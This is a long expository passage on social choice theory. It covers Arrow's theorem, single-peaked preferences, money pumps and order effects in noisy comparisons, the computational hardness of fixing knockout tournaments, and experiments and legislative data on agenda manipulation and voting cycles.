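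The Borda count has no such problem, because it uses all the comparisons at once, but its result depends on which options are on the ballot. In the five-voter example, when two voters rank the options b, c, a, option b wins the Borda count. If somebody removes c beforehand, a beats b by three votes to two. If the two voters' true ranking is b, a, c, they can exploit this dependence and still get b elected by claiming to prefer c to a.

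Iain McLean has defended IIA by arguing that rules without it are grossly open to this kind of misrepresentation. Gerry Mackie objects that IIA excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would require the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Mackie's objection is a good reason not to treat IIA as a basic requirement of fairness, but it does not answer the practical worry that voters will misstate their rankings.

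Arrow proved in 1951 that we can't, in general, combine the advantages of the two methods. Suppose a rule turns any combination of voters' rankings of at least three options into a group ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow showed that if the rule satisfies IIA and puts one option above another whenever every voter does, it has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

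For agendas, this means that majority voting shares its problem with every other way of deciding between pairs that depends only on the voters' rankings of the two options, respects unanimity and has no dictator. For some combination of rankings, the results of such a rule will not form a ranking. If the rule never produces a tie, the results must then contain a cycle of three options, and the winner of a sequential elimination among those three will depend on the order in which they are compared. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

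Allowing ties seems to offer a way to avoid order effects. Plott showed that path independence does not need a full ranking. Transitive strict preferences are enough, even if ties are not transitive. Suppose a group prefers a to c but regards b as tied with each of them. If it picks every option that no other option beats, it picks a and b from the full set and reaches the same result however we divide the options.

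This has a serious drawback, however. Allan Gibbard proved that if a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and only its ties are intransitive, there must be an oligarchy. The whole group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do. Each oligarch also has a veto, so if one of them strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot prefer y to x. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

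The escape also works only if the group keeps every tied option. A committee that has to drop one option after each vote might break the tie between a and b in favour of b, and then the tie between b and c in favour of c. It would end up with c, even though it prefers a to c.

### Preferences along a single line

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any way. In 1948 Duncan Black found that majority voting is transitive when preferences follow a common pattern called single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less as they get farther from it in either direction. Voters' preferences about the size of a budget often have this form, and their preferences among parties on a left-right scale may have it too.

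When preferences are single-peaked, the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. If voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite option, the median voter is the one in the middle. This voter and everyone to their left form a majority, and all of them prefer the median voter's favourite to any option on its right. The same argument works in reverse for options on its left. If we remove the winner, preferences among the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those beats all the others. Repeating this step gives a complete ranking in which each option beats every option below it.

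The three-voter cycle doesn't fit this pattern. If three options lie on a line, no voter with single-peaked preferences can rank the middle one last. In the cycle, each option is some voter's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

Black's result needs an odd number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with an example of two voters, whose rankings are c, a, b and b, c, a. These are single-peaked if the options lie in the order b, c, a. Both voters prefer c to a, but they disagree about the other two pairs. Suppose the chair breaks ties in favour of b over c and of a over b. If b and c meet first, b wins and then loses to a, so a is chosen although both voters prefer c. The chair can prevent this by breaking ties according to a fixed ranking that is single-peaked along the same line, because the ranking then acts as an extra voter and makes the total odd.

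Single-peakedness also prevents order effects only when each vote is between single options. In the earlier example of left, centre and right proposals, voters had single-peaked preferences, but sincere voting still eliminated the centre when the first vote grouped left with right. The result also does not extend to policies that vary in two or more dimensions, where McKelvey's theorem applies.

### Choosing from a list

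Plott's definition applies to sets, which have no order. But people often meet options one after another, and they may choose differently when the same options come in another order. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, therefore analysed rules for choosing one option from a list, and considered two conditions on these rules. A rule satisfies partition independence if cutting any list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. A rule satisfies a list version of IIA if removing an unchosen option never changes the choice.

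Rubinstein and Salant prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose the list version of IIA holds and a wins from the whole list. If we cut the list in two, a must win from its own part and beat the winner of the other part, since both comparisons only remove losers from the original list. Conversely, suppose partition independence holds and a wins from the whole list. If we cut the list anywhere after a, then a wins from the first part and beats the winner of the second. So if we delete an option after a, a still wins from everything before the gap and beats the winner of everything after it, which means a wins from the shortened list. The same argument in reverse covers options before a.

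A choice rule meets these conditions if and only if the chooser ranks the options, possibly with ties, and picks either the first or the last of the top-ranked options on the list. (The choice between first and last may differ from one group of tied options to another.) Order can therefore affect the choice even under partition independence, but only when options tie for the top. One example is Herbert Simon's satisficer, who takes the first acceptable option, or the last option on the list if none is acceptable. If we also require that reordering a list never changes the choice, only strict rankings remain.

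Some familiar ways of choosing fail the test. Rubinstein and Salant describe choosers who value options consistently but give their current favourite a bonus when they compare it with each new option. This bonus can make the agenda matter. Suppose x is worth 0 points, y is worth 2 and z is worth 4, and the chooser switches only for a gain of more than 3 points. Going through the list x, y, z, the chooser keeps x over y and then switches to z. If the list is cut after x, the chooser first keeps y over z, because z is only 2 points better. But y is also only 2 points better than x, so x wins, although it is the worst of the three.

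### Money pumps

Individuals may have cyclic preferences too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit set out the standard "money pump" argument that such people can be exploited. Suppose you prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and you own b. You would pay a small fee to exchange b for a, another to exchange a for c, and a third to exchange c for b. You then own b again but have paid three fees, and the trader can start over. Whoever sets the order of your comparisons can also exploit the cycle without any payments, as with the three voters.

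One reply is that the pump works only on people who treat each offer as if it were the last. Suppose you know what the three offers will be, and that the trader will leave as soon as you refuse one. If you gave up a for c at the second offer, you would then exchange c for b, which you like less than a. So you accept the first offer and refuse the second, having paid one fee for something you prefer to what you started with.

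Foresight helps less against a trader who keeps coming back. Suppose the trader will visit three times whatever you do, each time offering to replace what you own with the option you prefer to it. You will accept on the last visit. On the second, accepting means you finish one step further round the cycle than if you refuse, and you always prefer the option one step further on. The same is true on the first visit. As long as the fees are small enough, you accept all three offers and end up with b again, having paid three fees. The far-sighted voters in the model by Ali and colleagues went wrong in much the same way. You could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, but only if you could stick to that decision.

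The agenda still matters when a person looks ahead. In a sequential elimination among a, b and c, such a person ends up with the option that beats the last one on the list, as a group of strategic voters does.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that cyclic choices are not always irrational. Suppose a beats b in 55 percent of their races, b beats c in 60 percent, and c beats a in 65 percent. A gambler who backs the likelier winner in each race will make cyclic choices. The gambler might pay to exchange a bet on a against b for one on b against c, or for one on c against a. But c against a offers the best chance of winning, so a gambler who holds that bet has no reason to pay for another exchange, and nobody can keep taking the gambler's money by offering more. The organiser of a knockout can still manipulate the agenda by arranging the races to suit one of the runners.

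They also give an example in which the cycle comes from how a person feels about gains and losses. Three gambles pay different amounts in three equally likely situations:

| Gamble | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| b | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| c | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same chances of the same prizes, but a pays $100 more than b in two situations and $200 less in one. Someone who gives more weight to two small advantages than to one large disadvantage will choose a over b, and for the same reason b over c and c over a. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) also starts from the idea that the value of a difference need not be proportional to its size, and argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases.

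### Order effects from noise alone

Transitive preferences don't prevent order effects when comparisons are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 showed. In that example, a beats b with probability 2/3, b beats c with probability 2/3, and a beats c with probability 4/5. We can derive the example's figures from these probabilities because each step of the elimination is a single comparison and the errors are independent.

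If a is one of the first two options, it has to beat both b and c. The probability of this is

2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 = 0.533

If a enters last, it faces b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, so its chance of winning is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 4/5) = 32/45 = 0.711

For c, the corresponding figures are

1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 = 0.067

(2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/45 = 0.244

The next table compares these chances with the average over random orders and with Luce's probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for a single choice from all three options.

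| Option | Enters first or second | Enters last | Random order | One choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.533 | 0.711 | 0.593 | 0.571 |
| b | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.281 | 0.286 |
| c | 0.067 | 0.244 | 0.126 | 0.143 |

Entering last adds exactly 8/45, or 0.178, to each option's chance of winning. Suppose we settle all three pairs before the elimination begins. If one option beats both others, it wins in any order. Otherwise the results form a cycle, and the last entrant wins. So the advantage of entering last equals the probability that random errors produce a cycle. This advantage raises a's chance by a third and more than triples c's.

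In the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle among three options is most likely when they are equally strong, with probability 1/4. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, studied a broader class of noisy choosers, who form a new random impression of both options in each comparison and prefer the one that comes out higher. They proved that the probability of a cycle among three options can't exceed 8/27, or about 30 percent, so the advantage of entering last can't exceed 8/27 either.

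A random order is fair to all the options in advance, but it doesn't reproduce Luce's probabilities. It slightly raises the strongest option's chance of winning and lowers the chances of the other two. If a and b meet first, the survivor would have to face c with their combined strength of 6 to reproduce Luce's probabilities. Then c would win with probability 1/7, and a would win with probability 2/3 × 6/7 = 4/7. But the survivor actually has only its own strength, 4 or 2. The final result therefore depends on the order of comparisons, even though the pairwise probabilities satisfy Luce's IIA.

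*On path independent stochastic choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2018) shows that this conflict between Luce's model and path independence also appears in average choices. A shopper who is equally likely to buy any item on sale spends $5 on average if the items cost $4 and $6, and also if the only item costs $5. Adding a $20 item raises the average to $10 in the first case and $12.50 in the second, but path independence would require the two averages to stay equal. Luce's model satisfies a weaker condition, which Ahn and colleagues call partial path independence. When two sets with no options in common are combined, the average choice must lie between the averages for the separate sets, but its exact position may depend on what each set contained. Together with two technical conditions, this property fully characterises the continuous version of Luce's model.

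The next table shows how quickly repeating each comparison reduces the effect of the order when the winner of each pairing is the option that wins most of a fixed number of independent comparisons.

| Comparisons per pairing | a enters first or second | a enters last | Advantage of entering last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.711 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.781 | 0.117 |
| 9 | 0.838 | 0.873 | 0.035 |

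Closely matched options need far more repetitions than these. If one option has strength 11 and another 10, the stronger wins 52 percent of single comparisons and only about 56 percent of best-of-nine series.

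## Proofs and computation on rigging a knockout bracket

An organiser who sets the order of a sequential elimination can make any option in the top cycle win. A knockout bracket gives the organiser less control. In a balanced bracket, the number of options n is a power of two and no option skips a round, so the winner has to win log2(n) matches, which is three with eight options and six with 64. The last entrant in a sequential elimination needs only one win, however many options there are.

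Take the earlier example in which x beats y, y beats z and w, z beats w and x, and w beats x. There are only three possible brackets:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| x–y and z–w | x–z | z |
| x–z and y–w | z–y | y |
| x–w and y–z | w–y | y |

Options x and w can never win the bracket, because each beats only one other option. But both can win when the options are compared sequentially, x under three of the 12 orders and w under one.

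The order that elects w does so even though every voter prefers z to w. This cannot happen in a bracket of four. If every voter prefers z to w, then z beats w and every option that w beats. To win the bracket, w would have to win two matches, and since it loses to z, it would have to beat both of the other options. But then z would beat all three and win every bracket.

With eight options, a knockout bracket can choose an option that every voter ranks below another. Suppose every voter ranks b directly below a, so that b beats everything else that a beats, including c, d and e. Suppose also that f beats a, c beats f and g, and d beats h. The organiser puts b against e and d against h in one half of the bracket, and a against f and c against g in the other. Then f eliminates a, c eliminates f, and b wins by beating e, d and c, although every voter prefers a.

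### The tournament fixing problem

The tournament fixing problem is to decide, given the win graph, whether some seeding makes the organiser's preferred option (the favourite) win. Vu, Altman and Shoham began the computational study of such questions in 2009. For a sequential list the answer is easy to compute, because it only requires checking whether chains of wins lead from the favourite to every other option. Vassilevska Williams (2010) notes in *Fixing a Tournament* that the problem is also easy if the organiser can choose a bracket of any shape; the difficulty comes from requiring the bracket to be balanced.

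Swapping the two sides of a match changes nothing, so there are n!/2^(n−1) different brackets for n options. That is 315 for eight options and about 639 million for 16. For the 128 players in the Wimbledon men's singles, it is about 2.27 × 10^177.

For several years nobody knew whether a fast method could find a winning seeding without searching through the possibilities. *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*, by Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, proves that the problem is NP-complete, a result they first published in 2014. We can check a proposed seeding quickly by working through its n − 1 matches. But a fast method that always found a winning seeding when there was one would also give us fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

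The proof turns a logic puzzle into a bracket. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution is an assignment that satisfies every clause. In the bracket, the favourite can win only if certain other options each win their own group of 16. The group for each variable has 18 candidates, so two must go elsewhere, and the win graph allows these two to stand for either "true" or "false". Other groups have only 14 candidates, and their two spare places represent clauses. An option can fill a clause's place only if it stands for a value that satisfies that clause. A winning seeding therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

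### Conditions that guarantee a winning seeding

The problem is hard in general, but Vassilevska Williams found several conditions under which an organiser can always construct a winning seeding quickly. Most of these conditions concern kings. An option is a king if, for every option X that beats it, it beats some option Y that beats X. The kings make up the uncovered set.

A king that beats at least n/2 options can always win. Suppose the favourite f beats a1, a2, a3 and a4 and loses to b1, b2 and b3. Suppose also that a1 beats all three b's, which beat the other a's. The organiser can use this bracket:

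| Round | Matches (winner first) |
|---|---|
| 1 | f–a2, a3–a4, a1–b1, b2–b3 |
| 2 | f–a3, a1–b2 |
| Final | f–a1 |

The general proof builds the bracket one round at a time. The organiser first arranges as many matches as possible in which an option that loses to the favourite eliminates one that beats the favourite. The favourite then plays a spare option that it beats. As far as possible, the remaining options that beat the favourite play each other, as do those that lose to it. Any surviving option that beats the favourite still loses to some surviving option that the favourite beats, since otherwise the organiser could have arranged another match of the first kind. So the favourite remains a king, and it still beats enough options for the same step to work in the next round.

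A king that beats one option fewer may be unable to win the bracket. In the four-option example, x is a king because it beats y, which beats the other two, but x cannot win because y is the only option it beats. With eight options, a king f also cannot win if it beats only a1, a2 and a3, and a1 is the only one of them that beats any of the four b's. At least two b's survive the first round and at least one survives the second, so if f reaches the final, it meets a b and loses. A sequential list could still elect f if a1 came second to last and f came last.

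Vassilevska Williams proved that some bracket always lets a "superking" win. A superking is a king with an extra property: every option that beats the king loses to at least log2(n) of the options the king beats. A superking may itself beat few options. For example, if a1, a2 and a3 each beat all four b's, f can win the eight-option bracket even though it beats only three options.

If nothing that beats an option has more pairwise wins than it does, an organiser can also seed the bracket so that the option wins. This condition always holds for a Copeland winner, an option with the most pairwise wins. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) show in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* that an organiser can do the same for two other kinds of strong option: one that comes top of a ranking that contradicts as few of the pairwise results as possible, and one that wins most often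 in the long run if the winner stays on to face a randomly chosen challenger. A bad draw can still eliminate all of these options.

Small departures from the conditions can make the problem hard again. In *Fixing Tournaments for Kings, Chokers, and More*, Kim and Williams prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the favourite is a king that beats a quarter of the options. It is also NP-hard if the options that beat the favourite may have even 1 percent more wins than the favourite.

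Seeding rules can also limit an organiser's ability to rig the bracket. Many sports keep the top two seeds apart until the final and the top four apart until the semi-finals. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) shows that under such rules a king may be unable to win even if it beats all but one of the other players. Suppose the organiser's favourite loses only to the first seed, and only the second seed can beat the first. The top two seeds can't meet before the final, so the first seed always reaches it and would beat the favourite there. Seeding is a simple way for an honest event to restrict manipulation, but the general problem remains NP-complete.

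### Favourites with few wins or few defeats

Two papers from 2026 examine when a computer can solve the problem exactly without these conditions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that are fast when the favourite beats very few options or loses to very few.

If the favourite beats ℓ options, it can win at most ℓ matches, so it cannot win the bracket if n is greater than 2^ℓ. Otherwise, an exact search takes roughly 2^n steps, which is at most about 2^(2^ℓ). That limit is 65,536 for ℓ = 4 but about 1.8 × 10^19 for ℓ = 6, so the search is practical only if the favourite beats very few options. Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better unless logic puzzles of the kind described above are easier to solve than most computer scientists believe.

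The other case, in which only k options beat the favourite, is harder to prove. The organiser must get rid of those k before they meet the favourite. When k is below log2(n) and a winning seeding exists, at least one winning seeding eliminates one or more of the k in every round until none are left. The algorithm can then look for a small pattern of matches that eliminates them, instead of searching through whole brackets. Its running time grows steeply with k but much more slowly with n.

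Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods*, show that the problem stays hard under other restrictions that might seem to simplify it. If the favourite belongs to no cycle, the problem is trivial, because the favourite can win only if it is a Condorcet winner. But the problem is NP-hard even when deleting a single pairwise result would remove the favourite from every cycle. It is also hard when the options the favourite beats form a perfect ranking and the options that beat it form another.

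### What hardness means for 8 or 16 options

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as brackets get larger, so small brackets can still be easy to rig. With eight options, a computer can try all 315 brackets almost instantly. With 16, it can avoid trying all 639 million by working out which options can win each group of four, then each group of eight, and finally the whole bracket. An option can win a group if the group can be split into halves so that it can win one half and an option it beats can win the other. Checking this takes fewer than half a million splits. Even with 32 options, the 2^n in Kim and Williams's faster algorithm is only about four billion. The hardness proof uses at least 32 options for every variable in the puzzle, so a puzzle with three variables, which anyone can solve by hand, becomes a bracket of 128.

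An exhaustive check of small cases can also catch mistakes in proofs. Liu and colleagues found an eight-option counterexample to a lemma published by Kim and Williams in 2015. The favourite beats a1, a2 and a3 and loses to b1, b2, b3 and b4. Within each group, the option with the lower number wins. Option a1 beats b3 and b4, a2 beats b2, a3 beats b1, and the b's win all their other matches against the a's. The lemma implied that some bracket would let the favourite win, but none does. The favourite would have to beat all three a's, so its opponent in the final would be an a that had won a half of the bracket containing three b's. Options a2 and a3 can't do this because each beats only one b. Option a1 can't either, because any three b's include b1 or b2, and a1 would have to face one of them and lose.

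The main obstacle to rigging a small bracket is knowing which option would win each pairing. The full win graph for 16 options covers 120 pairs, while the bracket itself compares only 15. An organiser who had to run all 120 comparisons first would lose the bracket's advantage of needing so few. One with past results or a good model of the judges may not need to run them.

The win graph must also give the favourite enough wins. Kim and colleagues study random win graphs in which the weaker option beats the stronger one with a small probability p. They prove that when p is at least 64 ln(n)/n, almost every such win graph for a very large bracket allows every option to win under some seeding. Since the stronger option must be more likely to win, p has to be below one half, and the bound meets that condition only in brackets of 1,024 or more options. With eight options and a 10 percent chance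 of an upset, the weakest option gets the three wins it needs in only about 2.6 percent of win graphs. With 16 options, it gets the necessary four in about 5.6 percent.

These theorems also assume that the organiser sees every result before choosing the seeding. If the organiser must choose first, the weakest of eight options needs three upsets in a row to win, and its chance of doing so is one in 1,000 under any seeding.

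### Uncertain results

When the organiser knows only the probability of each result, they look for the seeding that gives their favourite the best chance of winning. That chance is easy to calculate for a given bracket. An option's chance of winning a round is its chance of reaching that round multiplied by its average chance of beating the opponents it might meet there.

Suppose four options have Bradley–Terry strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each match is a single comparison. The table gives the range of winning chances an organiser can produce by choosing the order of a list or the seeding of a bracket.

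| Strength | Sequential list | Balanced bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47–75% | 55–63% |
| 4 | 18–45% | 24–32% |
| 2 | 4–30% | 8–16% |
| 1 | 1–19% | 3–5% |

The organiser can make the weakest option 25 times as likely to win by choosing the order of a list, but less than twice as likely by choosing the bracket. The best bracket for the strongest option pairs it with the weakest in its first match.

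For large brackets, finding the best seeding is at least as hard as the original problem. Aziz and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can approximate the best chance to within a fixed factor unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. This is because the best chance is either 0 or 1 when all results are certain, and any such approximation would distinguish the two cases. However, *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information* (Blažej, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) identifies properties that let an organiser find a good schedule efficiently despite uncertain results.

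Sequential elimination also appears in this literature as "challenge the champ", in which each newcomer plays the current champion. Bhaskar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Value Maximization in Challenge the Champ Tournaments with Probabilistic Outcomes*, consider an organiser who wants popular players to win as many matches as possible, whoever wins overall. The organiser looks for an order that guarantees many such wins even if every uncertain match goes badly.

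One of their examples has two popular players, a and b, and eight unpopular ones. Player a is sure to beat four of the unpopular players, b is sure to beat the other four, and all the other results that matter are uncertain. The best fixed order guarantees seven wins for popular players. An organiser who can choose each challenger after seeing the previous result can guarantee eight. Player a first plays the four it is sure to beat, then faces the other four unpopular players one at a time. If one of them beats a, the organiser brings in b next, and b beats that player and all the remaining ones.

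Finding a fixed order that comes close to the best guarantee is NP-hard in general, but an organiser who adapts the order as results come in can quickly find one that achieves at least half of the theoretical maximum. Being able to react to earlier results makes the agenda more powerful, as it does for the setter who makes proposals in real time.

### Making brackets more robust

An organiser may also try to change match results instead of the seeding. Kim and Williams point out that log2(n) bribes are enough to make any of n options win (three bribes for eight options), since it needs only that many opponents to lose on purpose.

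In *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (2025) design brackets that withstand some changed results. They assume that one option truly beats all the others, but nobody knows which. Each option takes several places in an enlarged bracket, so an option that loses from one place because of a changed result can still win from another. The design adapts methods for sending messages over an unreliable line, with changed results treated as corrupted bits. A bracket for n options needs at most ⌈1.44 log2(n)⌉ + 3k rounds to withstand k changed results on every path from a first-round place to the final. When k is large, the bracket can withstand changes to nearly a third of the matches on each path.

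This design requires a very large number of matches. Efremenko and colleagues estimate the total at roughly 2(2^(3k) + n^1.44), but a complete bracket with that many rounds has about 2^(3k) *times* n^1.44 matches. The simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary bracket and decide each match by the best of 2k + 1 games. The table compares the two methods for eight options, using the upper limit on the number of rounds.

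| Changed results per path | Games in best-of series | Matches in the enlarged bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 21 | Up to 255 |
| 2 | Up to 35 | Up to 2,047 |
| 3 | Up to 49 | Up to 16,383 |

Some matches in the enlarged bracket would pair an option with itself and can be skipped. Even so, with eight options, a best-of series takes far fewer games, and a round robin would need only 28 matches. Efremenko and colleagues object that repeating games protects against a smaller share of changed results, always less than a sixth of the games on a path for eight options. That matters if an opponent can corrupt a fixed share of all games, but not if the number of false results is small.

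Both methods rely on a Condorcet winner, which would win any ordinary bracket if every result were correct. They therefore guard against false results but not against an organiser who exploits a cycle. Repeating a match also fails if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

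## Experiments with committees and the records of legislatures

The proofs assume that whoever sets the agenda knows which option would win each vote. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to steer a real meeting's decision without knowing this for certain. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which types of aircraft to offer its members, and how many. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about these. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

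Choosing among a few hundred fleets would take a few hundred votes, even by sequential elimination. Under the agenda, the group instead voted on one feature at a time, such as the number of planes or the type that would supplement the main one. Each vote eliminated all the fleets that lacked the winning feature. Levine and Plott designed the agenda to lead to the fleet they wanted.

The members voted 14 to 6 for seven planes and tied 10 to 10 on the secondary type. The chairman tried to take the questions in a different order, but the club kept to the agenda and ended up with the fleet that Levine and Plott had planned. Levine and Plott later sent the members a questionnaire about their preferences, and the answers showed that a different fleet was the Condorcet winner.

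That fleet could lose because the members were voting between sets of fleets. Suppose a club of three members can have six or seven planes, with X or Y as the secondary type, and that the members value the four possible fleets as follows:

| | Six with X | Six with Y | Seven with X | Seven with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

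Six planes with X is the Condorcet winner. But if the club votes on the number first, and everyone supports the number in their favourite fleet, members 1 and 2 choose seven. Members 1 and 3 then choose X, so the club gets seven planes with X. If the club votes on the type first, members 1 and 3 choose X and members 2 and 3 then choose six, so the club gets the Condorcet winner.

The flying club's vote is good evidence that an agenda can change what a real group chooses, but it comes from a single meeting. The tie shows that one question was finely balanced, and we can't know what the same members would have done with another agenda. They filled in the questionnaire after the decision, which may have affected their answers.

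### The laboratory series

Levine and Plott therefore repeated the exercise in a laboratory, where they could set the preferences. A committee of 21 participants chose one of five options, and each person's payment depended on which option won. The experimenters kept the payoffs the same and used four different agendas, each designed to make a particular option win.

Three of the agendas produced the intended option. Under the fourth, the committee held a straw vote and then chose the Condorcet winner. If the committees had picked at random, the chance of at least three of the four agendas succeeding would have been about 3 percent. Four trials are too few to show how reliable the method is, but Plott and Levine could reasonably conclude that the club's decision had not been an accident.

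The straw vote probably mattered because people learned from it what the others wanted. With enough of this information, they could look ahead to where each set would lead, which protects a Condorcet winner. So an agenda of this kind works best on people who don't know one another's preferences, such as members who haven't discussed the whole list of options together.

To design the agendas, Plott and Levine needed to predict how people choose between sets. They assumed that a voter follows one of three rules, and treated the choice of rule as random. A voter may pick the set that contains their favourite option, avoid the set that contains their least favourite, or pick the set with the higher average value. In the three-member club, the rules give different results in a first vote on the number of planes:

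| Rule | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set with the best option | Seven | Seven | Six | Seven |
| Avoid the set with the worst | Six | Six | Seven | Six |
| Set with the higher average | Six | Six | Seven | Six |

So an agenda that works on voters who follow the first rule would fail here on voters who follow either of the other two. The safest agenda for a manipulator is one in which most voters would choose the same set under all three rules.

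An organiser can also divide the people instead of the options. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, describe experiments in which a designer with limited knowledge of the participants' preferences assigned them to subcommittees. The designer also picked the chairs, the voting rules and the alternatives open to each subcommittee, but could not dictate the choice. The group's decision was usually close to the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition has both the power and the desire to change. The designer could move the decision in a preferred direction by shaping which coalitions had that power, and the participants still thought the procedure was fair.

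### Trading votes across an agenda

Many committees vote on a series of separate proposals, any number of which can pass. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that the order of these votes matters because people return favours, even though no proposal eliminates another.

Participants voted in committees of three on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. The table shows the members' total payoffs for some of the possible outcomes.

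| Proposals passed | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's only | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| A's and B's | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These outcomes form a cycle. Everyone prefers passing all three proposals to passing none, but a majority prefers passing none to passing only A's, only A's to both A's and B's, and both A's and B's to all three. If the members are selfish and look ahead, no proposal passes, whatever the order. Two members lose from the last proposal and have no reason to support it, so nobody can expect a reward for supporting an earlier one.

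Some people, however, reward support even when doing so leaves them worse off. Member B may therefore vote for A's proposal in the hope that A will later vote for B's. This helps early proposals, because members whose own proposals are still to come have a reason to win favour. The member whose proposal comes last has to rely entirely on the others' gratitude.

The experiment's 225 participants each took part in 12 rounds with changing partners, so that nobody could build up a reputation. In some sessions a computer put the proposals in random order, and in others one member of each committee chose the order as chair. Fischbacher and Schudy also varied whether members could see how the others had voted or only whether each proposal had passed.

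Early proposals did better, whoever chose the order. Most chairs used their power selfishly, and they profited from it, particularly when votes were public. Members disadvantaged by the order supported the chair's proposal less often, mostly when votes were secret, but not enough to stop the manipulation. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members, and committees with a chair passed more proposals than those with a random order. Each proposal passed in this game raised the total payoff by two points, so letting someone control the agenda made the committees better off on average.

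This order effect depends on members knowing what each proposal is worth to the others. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which preferences were private and ballots secret. Chairs in that experiment used the order to signal their own priorities instead of building coalitions, and their control of the order had almost no effect on what people earned.

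### Majority rule without a stable outcome

McKelvey's theorem suggests that a committee might wander from one policy to another when every policy loses to some alternative. Jan Sauermann (2020) tested this in *On the Instability of Majority Decision-Making*. Committees chose points on a plane by majority rule over 20 periods, and Sauermann varied the members' preferences so that only some committees had an unbeaten policy. Having an unbeaten policy made no difference to how much a committee's decisions moved around. Decisions moved more when the members' interests conflicted more.

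This does not contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the absence of a stable outcome is a poor predictor of how a committee will behave when no one leads it through a sequence of winning votes.

In all of these experiments, we know what the participants stood to gain, so we can compare the result with the win graph that the payoffs imply. But the participants may not have cared only about the money, and the committees were small and temporary. In elections and parliaments the stakes are real, but researchers have to infer the preferences.

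### How often real voters form cycles

In large electorates, researchers can estimate majority preferences from surveys or from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Grofman recounts a study with Scott Feld of the 1980 US presidential candidates. They found voters with every possible ranking of the candidates, yet the majority preferences formed a transitive order, which matched the usual left-right order. This did not require every voter to have single-peaked preferences, since those who didn't could largely cancel one another out.

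Barbaro and Steiner (2023), in *Plurality Rule, Majority Principle and Indeterminacy in German Elections*, used survey data to simulate voters' rankings of the district candidates in the 2017 Bundestag election. They found a Condorcet winner in every district. They had reason to expect cycles, because the party system had become more fragmented and the far left and far right may have more in common than a left-right line implies. The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well the simulated rankings represent each district's voters.

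Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, counted 25 cycles in 265 previously studied elections (9.4 percent). The elections ranged from small committees to national electorates, and they were not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to examine and publish a case if they suspect a cycle, so I expect the true rate to be lower, particularly in large electorates.

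Legislators don't rank all the options on a ballot, so cycles are harder to find in an assembly. One possible sign is a "killer amendment", which causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006) explain in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* that, when members vote sincerely, this requires a cycle in which majorities prefer the original bill to the status quo, the amended bill to the original, and the status quo to the amended bill.

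Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the recorded votes of the US House of Representatives from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 bills and resolutions in recorded final votes, and it had amended 26 of them by recorded vote. To narrow down the 26, they used NOMINATE, a statistical method that places legislators on a map according to how they vote. For each vote, a "cutting line" across the map separates the members predicted to vote yes from those predicted to vote no. If an amendment brings in a new issue, its line should run at a different angle from the line for the final vote. If the lines are parallel, the amendment probably just made the bill stronger or weaker.

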